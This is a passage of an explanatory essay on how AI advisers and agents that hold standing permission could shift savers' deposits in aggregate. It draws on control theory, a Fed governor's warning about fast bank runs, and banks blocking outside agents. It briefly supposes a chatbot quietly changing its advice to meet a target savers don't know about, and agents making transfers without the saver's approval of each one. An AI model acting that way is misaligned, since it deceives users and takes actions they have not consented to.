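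Fioravanti, Mareček and colleagues (2018) analyse this arrangement mathematically in *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles*. A central controller sees only the total use of some resource, compares it with a desired level and sends a signal to all the people or machines using it. These users have private objectives, respond with some probability and don't communicate with one another. For example, an electricity company might raise its price at six in the evening, and some households would then run their dishwashers later. The company can keep total demand near a target without records of individual households, even though no household shares that goal.

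A common kind of controller, which sets how strongly it acts by adding up its past errors, also poses a risk to individuals. Fioravanti and colleagues show that it can keep the total on target while each individual's long-run share depends on the state in which the controller started. Among the savers, the total could be right every month, while how often a particular saver moved her money depended on how the controller happened to start. Some other controllers avoid this problem.

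In the design that *Pseudo-perturbation-based Broadcast Control of Multi-agent Systems* (2018) describes, the agents need little connection to the overall plan. They all get an identical signal, follow identical rules and never communicate, but the controller has information about the state of the whole group. *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (2022) applies the same mathematics as Fioravanti and colleagues to AI systems and their users, and warns that even well-known AI systems don't always affect users equally over repeated interactions.

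These mathematical models assume stable patterns of response, but savers might stop trusting a chatbot that changed its advice to meet a target. Even if the control worked, the savers might not know that there was a target, whereas the treasurer knows what the $600 million is for and can object to it. Whoever set the target would be responsible for the total in a way that nobody was before.

### An AI that acts by standing permission

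A saver might instead let an AI agent move her money whenever it finds a better account. On Steve's definition, even a voice assistant becomes an agent once it can phone a hospital for its user, so the saver's AI is no longer only an adviser. She decides once, when she grants permission, and can refuse a later transfer only by withdrawing that permission or stopping the transfer in time. If every agent carries out its own recommendations, the share of advice acted on rises from 75 percent to nearly 100 percent.

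Permission also makes the response much faster. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned on November 16, 2026 that agents could notice signs of trouble at a bank and move customers' money at once. If many customers had similar agents, bank runs could unfold "in minutes", according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026). CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that he saw this risk even with legitimate agents. Each agent could be serving its own customer well without aiming for any total amount of withdrawals.

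The same is true of a slower outflow. In The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026), the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warns that agents could move household cash into accounts paying 3.3 to 5 percent. The average US checking account pays 0.1 percent. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3 percent on them would cost the banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

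Such an outflow is still mostly hypothetical. The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?* reports that Meta's AI assistant Muse had more than 10 million downloads in the two months after its September 2026 launch. If every download led to a $1,000 transfer, the total would be $10 billion, or about 0.6 percent of those deposits. Reports of agents acting independently don't establish that unauthorised transfers are widespread, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

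Standing permission also makes the choice of model matter more. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested AI shopping agents in a mock online shop and found that different models produced very different market shares for the same products. A provider that replaced its model could therefore shift total demand even if no customer's tastes had changed. But the agents still couldn't correct the combined result as the treasurer can unless they had a target and information about the total. If they had both, they could correct it faster and more reliably than she could.

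When agents need permission to act, one refusal can also once again stop many actions. Citi doesn't allow outside agents to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there, although approved services can read some account data. JPMorgan blocks all outside agents until it has built its own protections. One bank can therefore stop agents from making transfers for millions of customers, but it could hardly stop those customers from making the transfers themselves on a chatbot's advice.

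It is unsettled who is responsible for even a single agent's actions. The Business Times reports that some banks are changing their agreements to hold customers responsible for what their agents do, while Bank of America is still working out who would be liable for payments that an AI authorises. Bank of America also wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and Barr wants banks to verify the customer's consent to each action. Either measure would restore a saver's chance to refuse a transfer, but she still wouldn't know how many other agents were trying to make the same transfer.
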